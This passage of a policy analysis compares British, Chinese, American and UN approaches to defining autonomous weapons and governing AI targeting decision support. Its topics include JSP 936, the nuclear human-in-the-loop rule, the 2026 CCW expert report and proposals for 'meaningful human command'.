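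A company that knows where its model fails has information officials need before they set military policy, though this gives the company no authority over that policy. Amodei says Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make these systems more reliable, and the Pentagon did not accept. Officials would have learned more from error rates measured in such work than from a contractual refusal, and they could have run the same tests on the models they bought instead.

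## British and Chinese definitions and the American nuclear rule

The test in the American directive on conventional weapons is whether a machine can select and engage a target by itself. Britain and China have used other tests, and the United States has a stricter rule for its nuclear weapons. All of these can be applied to the hypothetical strike, in which a drone changes its own route, a classifier flags a vehicle, planning software assigns a launcher and an officer approves.

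### Britain's former threshold

In 2011, British doctrine on unmanned aircraft defined an autonomous system as one capable of "understanding higher-level intent and direction", and the 2017 edition kept that requirement. The system also had to perceive its surroundings and choose a course of action without depending on human oversight. A machine that only followed programmed rules was "automated", no matter how much it did without human involvement.

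No weapon of the time understood anyone's intent, so under the British test the Harpy drone was only automated, as was Phalanx, which Parliament's research office, POST, lists among the automatic defences Britain operates. Britain's promise not to develop fully autonomous weapons ruled out nothing that anyone could then build. The hypothetical strike would have counted as automated even without the officer, because a classifier that matches images does not understand why an army wants a vehicle destroyed.

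The high threshold kept long-accepted missile defences such as Phalanx out of a debate about future machines, but a definition can exclude those without excluding everything else. In 2018 a House of Lords committee on AI found that the British position limited the country's part in international debates, Army Technology reported. The roboticist Noel Sharkey told the outlet that most states at the UN looked instead at whether a weapon operates without further human intervention after launch, or selects and engages targets autonomously.

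It is debatable whether the language-model agents that Davidovic describes understand the goals people give them, but it would be hard to show that they don't meet the 2011 definition. That definition might therefore now cover a planning agent at a headquarters but still exclude an armed drone that attacks anything resembling a stored picture of a tank.

### The Lords' proposal and the government's refusal

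By 2023 the British government had no working definition. In evidence published by UK Parliament, Professor Christian Enemark told a second Lords committee that ministers seemed to prefer a policy on "AI-enabled weapons systems" and felt awkward about the word "autonomous". He called Britain "a bit of an international outlier".

In its December 2023 report, that committee urged the government to adopt a definition and proposed two, according to UK Defence Journal's *Government cautioned over use of AI in warfare*. Once activated, a "fully" autonomous weapon system could identify, select and engage targets with lethal force without further intervention by an operator. A "partially" autonomous one would have some decision-making autonomy in critical functions "such as identification, classification, interception and engagement".

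The second definition matters more for a linked chain. The invented strike would count as partially autonomous even though an officer approves it, because a classifier performs identification and classification. No other definition discussed so far gives that result. But the category is very broad. It would also include most homing missiles, and the committee attached no particular restriction to it. Officials could still argue that headquarters software is not part of the weapon system.

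*The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (UK Government, 2024) rejected both definitions. Ministers feared that campaigners and other states would treat any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning certain weapons, at a time when Russia was fighting in Ukraine. They also objected that the definitions were based on what a system could do, regardless of the controls on it. A ban might cover a weapon that could act alone even if its users always prevented it from doing so.

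The objection about potential has some force. A Patriot battery in manual mode is still capable of automatic fire, but it would be odd to treat it as though nobody controlled it. The treaty objection is a weaker answer to the committee, because the government accepted that the committee's members were not proposing a ban. The government could have used a definition only to decide which systems need a closer look, as the United States does.

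Britain has since come close to defining the term anyway. In a 2024 submission to the UN, it said it had no fully autonomous weapons, "meaning weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement" or outside human responsibility. This is nearly circular, because however much a weapon does by itself, it is not fully autonomous if officials judge the human involvement appropriate.

### Context-appropriate human involvement

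The phrase "context appropriate human involvement" comes from the Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious Safe and Responsible* (2022), which requires it in weapons that "identify, select and attack targets". The UK Government later explained that the right type and timing of involvement depend on factors such as the weapon's purpose, its surroundings and the threat. A fast air-defence system or a battle at sea might justify more autonomy than a crowded city. Involvement includes any point in a system's life at which qualified people influence or limit its behaviour, including design, testing and the setting of limits before use. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish of the ministry's own research laboratory, also covers the whole life of a system.

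The standard does not require a person to approve each target. Like the American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", it sets no minimum that a user could clearly breach.

The Ministry of Defence directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, puts the policy into practice. According to its cover note, a system's compliance depends on how it does something, not on what it does, so the ministry publishes no list of forbidden functions.

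JSP 936 reuses much of the old definition of an autonomous system but drops the requirement that the system understand intent. The system now only has to be "capable of acting on high-level goal-setting provided by human operators" and able to choose among courses of action without depending on oversight. Software can clearly meet this lower threshold. The label matters less than it did before, however, because the directive applies to AI at any level of autonomy.

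For linked systems, this scope is the biggest difference from the American directive. JSP 936 explicitly covers both software that recognises objects in surveillance data and decision-support tools that develop courses of action or allocate tasks. It therefore covers the classifier and the planning software in the invented strike, whether or not they count as part of a weapon.

Several requirements also deal with the connections between systems:

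- Project teams must consider "inter-system emergent effects and cascaded failures", which would include a wrong label that carries through into the strike plan.
- They must analyse which functions fall to people and which to AI, in every mode, and ensure that people remain accountable for the effects.
- Someone must set out where human involvement takes place for each agreed use, and look at it again if the use changes.
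- Where AI advises an operator, teams should identify the operator's other sources of information, to show how much influence the advice has.

The last of these would help establish whether an approval is more than a formality, because the analysis should show if the officer's only source is the classifier. But JSP 936 separates what staff "must" do from what they "should" do, and both this check and the general requirement to understand how an AI behaves among other systems are only things they "should" do. The cover note also describes the directive as in many ways an "ideal end state", because many of the tools for meeting it are still in development.

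Under JSP 936, the seniority of the person who reviews an AI project depends on the project's risk. AI used for "kinetic effects", meaning physical force, merits special attention. One of the ministry's top civil servants, or occasionally a minister, reviews the most serious ethical risks. Officials rate the risk that remains after safeguards are in place, so a project that counts the officer's approval as a strong safeguard can receive a lower rating and a more junior reviewer. If the officer has 58 seconds per file, that rating will be too low, and JSP 936 sets no minimum review time that would reveal the error.

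### Project Asgard

Project Asgard, the British Army's attempt to build such a chain, is a digital system meant to help soldiers find and attack targets at much greater distances, according to POST. The army took a prototype to a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025. Asgard will feed into the Digital Targeting Web, a larger project that connects "sensors", "deciders" and "effectors" across the armed forces. RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web* calls it a "targeting superstructure". The government announced £1 billion for the web in 2025 and promised a first version in 2026.

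POST describes the web as a decision-support system and gives two invented examples. In one, a ship detects drones heading for a British base, and data pass automatically to a headquarters, where people confirm the threat and send a jet. In the other, a radar detects a suspected tank, and the system tells a commander that a reconnaissance drone is nearby. The drone confirms the tank's position, and the system picks the best weapon. The second example ends before anyone authorises the shot. It shows how easily a description of a linked chain can omit the step on which the chain's legality depends, though it proves nothing about the real system.

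JSP 936 requires the army to explain where people control this chain, both for the connected system and for its parts. Britain's written policy therefore addresses the combination more directly than the Pentagon's does. Outsiders can't easily judge how good the analysis is, because JSP 936 provides for only as much openness as security allows.

Drone Wars UK's *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI* argues that faster targeting reduces people to "merely rubber-stamping" the machine's output. The group's director, Chris Cole, told Computer Weekly that faster targeting will "inevitably" mean more civilian casualties. Neither claim follows from speed alone, since commanders could use the saved time either to check each target more carefully or to process more targets. The group also calls the policy on AI weapons "vague to the point of meaninglessness", which is too harsh on JSP 936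 but a fair criticism of the phrase "context-appropriate".

### Whether Britain will let AI choose targets

At the end of May 2026, the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* reported that ministers were re-examining the principle that people should always choose a lethal weapon's targets. Some officials wanted human involvement to be optional. Al Carns, then armed forces minister, said there must be a human in the loop but that Britain must be able "to take the human out of the loop when required". Semafor's 1 June summary, *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), said officials were considering lifting requirements that humans always choose targets.

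The published policy, at least, contained no such requirement to lift. Carns said his view fitted the existing rules, and he was right, going by the text. Context-appropriate involvement can happen before launch, and he pointed out that some British missiles already fly forward, identify targets and strike them. Experts told the Financial Times that no specific British commitment explicitly bans removing people from targeting decisions. Making all human involvement optional would conflict with the 2022 policy, which states that there "must" be some.

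The reported change may therefore affect practice more than rules. MiGFlug's *The UK's Drones Won't Always Ask Permission to Fire* (2026), an aviation blog post, claims that under the Defence Investment Plan of 30 June, some weapons would make targeting decisions without a person authorising each strike. A blog's paraphrase is weak evidence of what a government plan contains, but the claim is consistent with what Carns said.

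Britain has since changed government, and Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, write that the new one has "doubled down" on military AI. In a recent parliamentary answer, the defence minister Luke Pollard repeated the commitment to context-appropriate human involvement in weapons that detect, select and engage targets, according to UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*. This wording has always allowed more than many people assumed. Its limits are unclear, but there is no public sign that anyone wrote it to avoid a stricter rule.

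### China's five characteristics

A working paper that China submitted to the UN talks in Geneva in 2022 divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. It lists five basic characteristics of the unacceptable kind, which closely follow a list in a Chinese paper from 2018.

| Characteristic | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Lethality | The system carries enough explosive or other means to kill |
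| Autonomy | No human intervenes or has control during the entire process of carrying out the task |
| Impossible to terminate | Nobody can stop the system once it has started |
| Indiscriminate killing | The system kills and maims regardless of conditions, circumstances and targets |
| Evolution | The system learns by itself and expands its capabilities beyond human expectations |

The paper does not state outright that a weapon must have all five characteristics to be unacceptable, but no other reading makes much sense. If any one were enough, every rifle would be unacceptable because it is lethal, and so would every artillery shell, because nobody can call it back. There might even be further conditions, since the paper says that unacceptable systems should include, but not be limited to, the listed characteristics.

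Five yes-or-no tests give 32 combinations, only one of which is unacceptable. The invented strike falls outside the unacceptable category because an officer intervenes. If an automatic "yes" replaced the officer, the strike would still fall outside it as long as somebody could switch the system off. Even without a switch, it would fall outside because the classifier tells trucks from tanks, however badly. It would also fall outside if the software stayed fixed after delivery. An automated jammer is outside the category because it is not lethal.

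Some real weapons also fall outside the definition. According to the Financial Times, the Ukrainian Saker Scout drone can look for 47 preset categories of military equipment, as well as infantry, and strike what it finds. If jamming cut its link so that no one could recall it, the drone would be lethal, autonomous and impossible to stop. It would still not meet the definition, because it looks for preset categories and so does not attack regardless of target.

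No competent army would want the weapon that remains, since it could attack its own side and nobody could stop it. The law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks. China, or anyone else, would therefore give up almost nothing by accepting a ban on this category.

The paper's other category, acceptable weapons, is more demanding. These weapons may be highly autonomous, but they must always remain under human control, people must be able to suspend them at any time, and they must comply with the law of war. If these conditions were requirements, they would be stricter than American policy in one respect, because a homing missile that nobody can recall would fail them. But the paper does not class every weapon that fails them as unacceptable. Most existing autonomous weapons probably fall between the two categories, and the paper does not explain what states should do about them.

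### The human in the nuclear loop

The US Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a presidential decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had jointly made a similar commitment that summer.

In the rule, "informing" refers to the steps before the President's decision, and "executing" refers to the steps after it, such as transmitting the order and launching the missile. If the rule applied only to the decision, a computer could report to the President that an attack was under way and recommend a response, and the President's signature would satisfy the rule. Because the rule also covers "informing", a person must take part in the critical steps in informing the President of what is happening.

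The first stages of American missile warning have long been automatic. Satellites detect the heat of a launch, radars later pick up the missile, and computers combine the data and predict where the missile will land. The rule cannot sensibly forbid this, because people could not do this monitoring themselves. It allows machines to detect, track, calculate and raise an alarm, provided that people assess the alarm before it becomes a warning to the President. It also seems to allow AI that helps people make that assessment. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, supported such tools in 2024 but insisted that AI must never make the decisions.

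Two false alarms show why that assessment matters. In November 1979, a training scenario got into the live warning system, and displays showed a massive Soviet attack. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip caused displays to show changing numbers of incoming missiles. Both times, officers checked with the satellite and radar sites, which had detected nothing. Those sites did not depend on the computer that produced the false warning, whereas an officer whose whole file repeats one outdated database entry has no independent source to check.

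Later texts mostly left out "informing". The defence act that President Biden signed in December 2024 put part of the policy into law. It made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the validation of communications from command authorities and the principle of positive human action in executing the President's decisions, but it did not mention the information that comes before a decision. In November 2024, Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was China's first such statement with the United States, but it does not cover the information behind the decision either. A Biden administration framework of October 2024 did keep both "informing" and "executing", in a list of forbidden uses of AI by national-security agencies.

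Even under the full wording, officials could treat a new layer of filtering software as routine and automate it, because no public text defines which actions are "critical".

### The same rule for conventional strikes

If the nuclear rule applied to the hypothetical strike, the officer's approval would not be enough. Someone would also have to check the critical information behind that approval, starting with the classifier's label.

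| Test | An officer approves the plan | An automatic "yes" replaces the officer |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's former definition | Not autonomous | Not autonomous, unless the software understands intent |
| Lords committee's proposal | Partially autonomous | Fully autonomous |
| Britain's present policy | Allowed if the involvement suits the context | Not expressly ruled out; people would need control at other points |
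| China's 2022 paper | Not unacceptable | Not unacceptable, unless it has all five characteristics |
| Nuclear rule, extended to conventional strikes | Forbidden if nobody checks the critical information | Forbidden |

The obvious objection is the number of strikes. Presidents have almost never had to consider using nuclear weapons, while American forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. Suppose people had to check what each target was, where it was, which civilians were nearby and whether the intelligence was current. If each of these four checks took ten minutes, 1,000 targets would require 40,000 minutes of work. Finishing in 24 hours would take about 28 people working at any one time, or 84 people across three shifts.

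Ukraine's government claims that its DELTA system supported up to 2,000 successful strikes a day in 2025, according to POST. At that rate the rule would require 168 people, plus more to review the nominations they rejected. These teams are larger than the one that used Maven in the American exercises, but far smaller than the targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An army could find the people, but it would lose some of the staff savings that made the software attractive.

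Speed is a harder problem, because four checks in a row take 40 minutes and a mobile rocket launcher may have left by then. Several people working at once could finish in ten minutes, but even that is far too long against an incoming missile, so the rule would need an exemption for defence like the one in the American directive. It would suit planned attacks on buildings best, because commanders often have days to prepare them. In Minab, the rule would have made somebody responsible for checking whether the school was still part of the naval base.

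The checks would also be less reliable than those in nuclear warning, which uses satellites and radars that work in different ways. The only evidence of a vehicle in a treeline may be one drone's video.

Staff also could not check everything the software leaves out. A classifier that searches thousands of images discards nearly all of them, and one of the discarded images might show children entering a building. A version of the rule for conventional weapons could realistically cover only the information that supports an attack. It would have to specify which checks are critical, because commanders under pressure would otherwise decide that few of them were.

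## The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

Britain, China and the United States wrote their definitions separately, but all three take part in United Nations talks in Geneva, where governments have spent a decade seeking a common definition. In September 2026, a group of experts there agreed on how to characterise an autonomous weapon. The group's drafts treated a weapon and the technology linked to it as one system, but only if that system can attack without human intervention.

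### A convention that works by consensus

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. Its protocols cover particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and many governments want to add one on autonomous weapons. Members decide by consensus, so individual countries can block a proposal that many others support, as the Turkish news channel Anews explains.

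In 2016 the members set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Its last mandate was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The instrument could be a treaty or a political declaration, so governments could work on its content while disagreeing about its legal force. The group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its report on 4 September 2026.

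### What the experts agreed

The group worked from a "rolling text" that its chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, revised as governments commented. He reworded its characterisation of an autonomous weapon several times. The Congressional Research Service (2025) quotes the version of November 2024, and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* quotes one from 2025. The later wording appears in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) and is quoted in Sari (2026).

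| Draft | How weapons and technology are joined | What the system does without human intervention |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | "an integrated combination" | Identifies and/or selects, and engages |
| 2025 | "an integrated combination" | Selects and engages |
| December 2025 | "a functionally integrated combination" | Identifies, selects and engages |
| June 2026 | A combination that includes "functionally integrated" components | Identifies, selects and engages |

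In June 2026 the text described a lethal autonomous weapon system as "a combination of one or more weapons and functionally integrated technological components" that could "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by its operator. The text kept the idea of integration, but "integrated" now described the technological components rather than the combination as a whole. "Functionally" seems to mean that the parts only have to work together, whether or not they share a casing, a manufacturer or a budget.

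Governments made more changes in the group's last week, so the June phrase may have changed. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought "many partly fundamental changes" at the last minute, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The final report prevails wherever its wording differs. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists it as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

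Hours before the adoption, In den Bosch put on record how the group understood the paragraph. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he said that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole paragraph. A system's purpose or primary function does not matter, and the group had not adopted proposals based on either. He also explained the phrase "specific group of targets", which works much like "specific target groups" in the Pentagon's directive. It means targets that the people planning or carrying out the attack "have themselves determined", such as a particular formation. If people choose only a category and the system decides which objects in it to attack, the system is still autonomous.

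The other elements concern the law of war, human control, testing and accountability. The December draft prohibits the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires. It also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To provide this, states should restrict the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself, and make sure that someone can deactivate it in time. The draft does not limit how many nominations each officer can approve. The closest provision is the limit on the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself.

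The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considered the July draft strong enough to start treaty negotiations, but found two serious gaps. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people. It also proposed restoring a restriction from earlier drafts, which limited other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus that carries soldiers for a day may be a lawful target that day and a civilian object the next morning, and a weapon that recognises buses cannot tell the difference. The same problem affects software that only nominates targets, because a building's status can also change, as with the school in Minab, which had once stood inside a naval base.

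### Whether the text covers a chain with an approving officer

The American directive does not say whether the classifier and the planning software in the hypothetical strike belong to the same weapon system as the launcher. Under the June wording on integration they could, because they work together with the launcher. If they do, a fully automatic version of the chain would clearly be an autonomous weapon.

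The drafts characterise an autonomous weapon as a system that identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention, so a single approval by an officer before launch is normally enough to exclude the chain of automated steps. They set no standard for the quality of that approval, so a hurried one counts as much as a careful one. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* describes selection without human intervention as the "definitional core" that separates autonomous weapons from decision support, and says governments have paid strikingly little attention to what selection means.

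The chair's emphasis on capability might bring some of these chains back into scope. If the plan goes straight to the launcher when an officer clicks "yes", and a technician could switch off the approval step in the software, the machines are capable of attacking alone, even if an officer has approved every strike so far. They lack that capability if the launcher crew hear the coordinates over the radio and enter them by hand. The American directive would treat both chains as semi-autonomous, because their owners intend an officer to select the targets.

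This reading would make a difference, but governments could argue that a chain without its approval step is a different system. They could also object, as British ministers did to the Lords' proposal, that it is wrong to judge a weapon by a potential that its users always restrain. The chair's explanation also carries less authority than the text itself, and the convention has no court to settle the question.

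The phrase "have themselves determined" may cause similar arguments about approval. If software lists 40 vehicles and an officer signs the list, a government will say that the officer determined the group. "Accepted" would be more accurate, unless the officer had time to look at the vehicles and remove some.

The December draft is broader than the Pentagon's policy on non-lethal force. Under the draft, a system can still be a lethal autonomous weapon even if people use it in a way that kills nobody, "such as to damage or destroy objects". It is less clear whether the draft covers an automated jammer, which usually does no damage.

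### The Review Conference of November 2026

At their Seventh Review Conference, from 16 to 21 November 2026, the convention's members gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons. In 2028, the group is due to recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether it should be a binding protocol.

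Supporters of a treaty had wanted a mandate to negotiate one immediately. Reaching Critical Will counted 42 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the 2025 text. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 by August 2026 and said that more than 95 countries supported a treaty during the conference. In October, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. These figures measure slightly different things, but all show broad support.

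The United States and Russia reportedly opposed an immediate mandate. Russia had said in September that existing law fully applies, that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. Türkiye joined the consensus on the experts' report but said the work should not become the basis for a binding treaty. Britain and China welcomed the report and asked for a new mandate that others could accept, but their statements did not call for binding rules.

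Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", although the Secretary-General had wanted a treaty concluded by the end of 2026. According to Anews, the ICRC regretted what it called a missed opportunity and again urged a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Austria had warned in September that another mandate only to deliberate would not settle the remaining disputes. The new mandate is somewhat better because it specifies what the talks should produce and by when, but any determined government can still block a binding protocol in 2028.

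Stop Killer Robots has suggested the General Assembly as another place to negotiate. A majority can vote to start talks there, but the resulting treaty would not bind governments that refused to join, which might include those with the most advanced weapons.

### Why states discuss targeting software elsewhere

Software that recommends targets to a person is largely outside the Geneva group's work, because the group's mandate covers only technologies "in the area of" lethal autonomous weapons. The group has also tried to stay neutral about technology. A landmine can count as an autonomous weapon without any AI, so governments have mostly discussed what a weapon does rather than how its software works.

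Decision support came onto the agenda through a different debate, about AI in general, and reports of its use in Gaza and Ukraine made the issue more urgent. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in the military domain, and the following spring the ICRC, campaigners and academics sent the Secretary-General their views. Governments also address military AI at the REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) summits and in an American-led political declaration, both outside the UN. Blanchard and Bruun found in June 2025 that no multilateral forum was dedicated to regulating decision support.

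### SIPRI's comparison

Blanchard and Bruun compared the two kinds of system to help governments decide whether to address them together. Both change people's role in decisions to use force, and both can shift part of those decisions to the designers, who define in advance what a target looks like. When either relies on AI, users may not be able to tell why the software produced a result, poor data or deliberate deception can cause errors, and the software may fail in surroundings it was not designed for. The same law of war applies to both, and with either, investigators may struggle to assign responsibility when many people shaped the outcome.

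| | Autonomous weapon | Decision support |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Carries out a targeting decision | Informs a person who makes one |
| Part of the targeting process | Execution of the mission | Potentially every phase |
| Legal judgement | The user makes it before activation and must foresee the effects | The user makes it with the software's help and may rely on it too much |
| Main precautions | Limits on target, time and area; a means of stopping it | Time, information and authority to challenge the output |
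| Uses outside targeting | Few | Many, such as logistics and forecasting |

The precautions rightly differ, because a kill switch is useful on a drone but does little when an officer trusts a wrong list of names. Limits on duration and area would not help either.

The comparison also describes how the categories can merge. In some experimental programmes, decision support connects to a fire-control system and automatically points a weapon at the target. If people merely approve what the software recommends, the system becomes a "de facto" autonomous weapon, according to the comparison, which gives Israel's Gospel system as an example of software that could become one without good controls, even if a human still formally gave authorisation.

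Three ways for governments to address military decision support systems have been proposed. The first is to add them to the existing talks on autonomous weapons, which would make use of a decade of expertise. But the talks would have to cover either a very narrow group of programs or so many that the discussion became superficial. The second is to set up a dedicated process, which could deal with the technology properly and bring in human rights law, for example on surveillance. But it would take time and money, and it might produce rules that contradict those on autonomous weapons. The third is to rely on general principles for military AI, which would keep governments flexible but probably provide few detailed safeguards.

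The paper does not choose between these options, arguing that the evidence could justify any of them and that the choice depends on political will. It recommends that states consider whether they need a dedicated process, apply what they have learned about human oversight of autonomous weapons, and fund research on questions specific to decision support.

### One set of talks or two

The best argument for negotiating on autonomous weapons separately from decision support is that states might never agree on a treaty covering all targeting software. The experts needed years to characterise a much smaller group of systems, and powerful governments still oppose binding rules on those. Armed forces already use decision support widely, so a proposal to restrict it would give these governments another reason to refuse. Compliance would also be harder to check, because the same program can plan supply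 routes and rank targets.

A treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not cover the more common chain, in which a person approves a target that software has recommended. A government could comply by adding an approval step that nobody has time to use. This could happen without any intent to evade the treaty. If the text explicitly permits any chain with a human intervention, armies that want speed will build such chains.

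A narrower link between the subjects may be more realistic. Blanchard and Bruun worry that covering only the decision support closest to autonomous weapons would be too limited a response, but those systems matter most to the problem of linked chains. Governments could cover software that sends target recommendations directly to a weapon, set requirements for the approval step, and leave logistics and forecasting to the wider debate on military AI. The December draft already asks states to prevent automation bias "as much as possible" in autonomous weapons. That measure would be at least as useful for an officer who approves a machine's proposals all day.

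### Legal reviews of new weapons and new links

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol might already cover some of this software. It requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state conducts its own reviews and does not have to publish them. The United States is not a party to the protocol but requires such reviews under its own policy. Türkiye, also not a party, stated in September that it would apply the experts' paragraph on reviews only in line with its own obligations.

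Autonomous weapons clearly need such a review. Blanchard and Bruun consider it less clear that decision-support software needs one, especially when it is a single component of a larger system. They report the ICRC's view that software built into a weapon platform is a "means" of warfare, and that software that influences how forces use their weapons is part of a "method". On that view, the classifier and the planning software in the invented strike would both need a review, though neither is a weapon.

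The ICRC's position fits the article's wording, because the article would not need the word "method" if it covered only hardware. But the ICRC's term "influences" has no obvious lower limit. A weather forecast influences how pilots use their bombs, yet no lawyer would review it as a method of warfare. A sensible limit might be to review only software that proposes targets or estimates civilian harm, but governments have not agreed on a limit.

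A new link between approved systems is an even harder case. Suppose army lawyers approved the launcher years ago because its missile hits what the crew aim at. Engineers now connect it to the classifier and the planning software. The missile is as accurate as before, so a second review of the launcher as a weapon would find nothing new. But the army now fires at targets that software has proposed and that an officer may have checked only briefly. The connection therefore raises a new question about the army's method, which is whether it can distinguish soldiers from civilians when it chooses targets this way.

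Armed forces connect systems constantly, however, and a legal review of every connection would waste lawyers' time. The December draft offers a useful criterion: states should review changes that have "a significant impact" on how an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. Applied to connections between systems, this would cover a link from the classifier to the launcher but not a new map display that isn't used for targeting. As drafted, the criterion is a recommendation and applies only to weapons that are already autonomous.

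### Control and command as standards for a whole chain

Campaigners and many governments have long asked for "meaningful human control" over weapons. The phrase has no agreed definition, and the expert group preferred "context-appropriate human judgement and control". A side event at the group's last session had "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title. Blanchard and Bruun describe a broad view behind the various terms that people must be able to reasonably foresee and control what a weapon does and its effects.

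This standard works well for a single weapon. A drone released over a city for a week would fail it, because the commander can hardly foresee what the drone will attack. The standard works less well for a chain of automated steps. The launcher in the invented strike passes easily, because it fires when the officer allows it and hits the approved position. The officer cannot foresee which vehicle the classifier will flag next or know which ones it has ignored, but the standard does not cover either problem, because neither is an effect of the weapon. To be of much use in assessing the chain, the standard would have to require control over the information behind the approval as well.

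*Meaningful Human Command* (2026), by four authors at Australian universities and RAND Australia, proposes a different standard. It argues that "control" assumes machines with little autonomy and people who manage them closely. It favors the model of mission command, in which a commander sets the purpose, the acceptable risk and the desired result, then trusts subordinates to work out how to achieve it. The commander also assigns responsibilities, sets constraints and monitors what happens.

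These tasks fit a linked chain better because they apply to how the chain is set up. A commander would have to decide how certain the classifier must be before it flags a vehicle, how many files each officer may receive, and who is responsible for the connection between the systems. According to the officers' accounts, such settings strongly influenced who died in Gaza. Monitoring would include tracking how often officers refuse a nomination.

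But mission command depends on trust between people who understand a situation in the same way, and a classifier doesn't understand the commander's purpose. The paper acknowledges part of this difficulty. Its table of command principles answers "Yes and No" to whether a machine can meet several of them. The paper also calls for a standard that restricts military advantages less than "control" does, which would probably permit more automation.

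The cited Australian doctrine shows how much more meaningful command might permit. It lists five elements of command: a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, and also makes decisions and leads. In a chain of automated steps, a commander can keep the first three while software makes most of the decisions. The commander could set careful limits in the morning and let the chain run all day without anyone looking at a target. Meaningful command would therefore be a useful duty for the people who design and run the chain, but someone would still have to check each strike.
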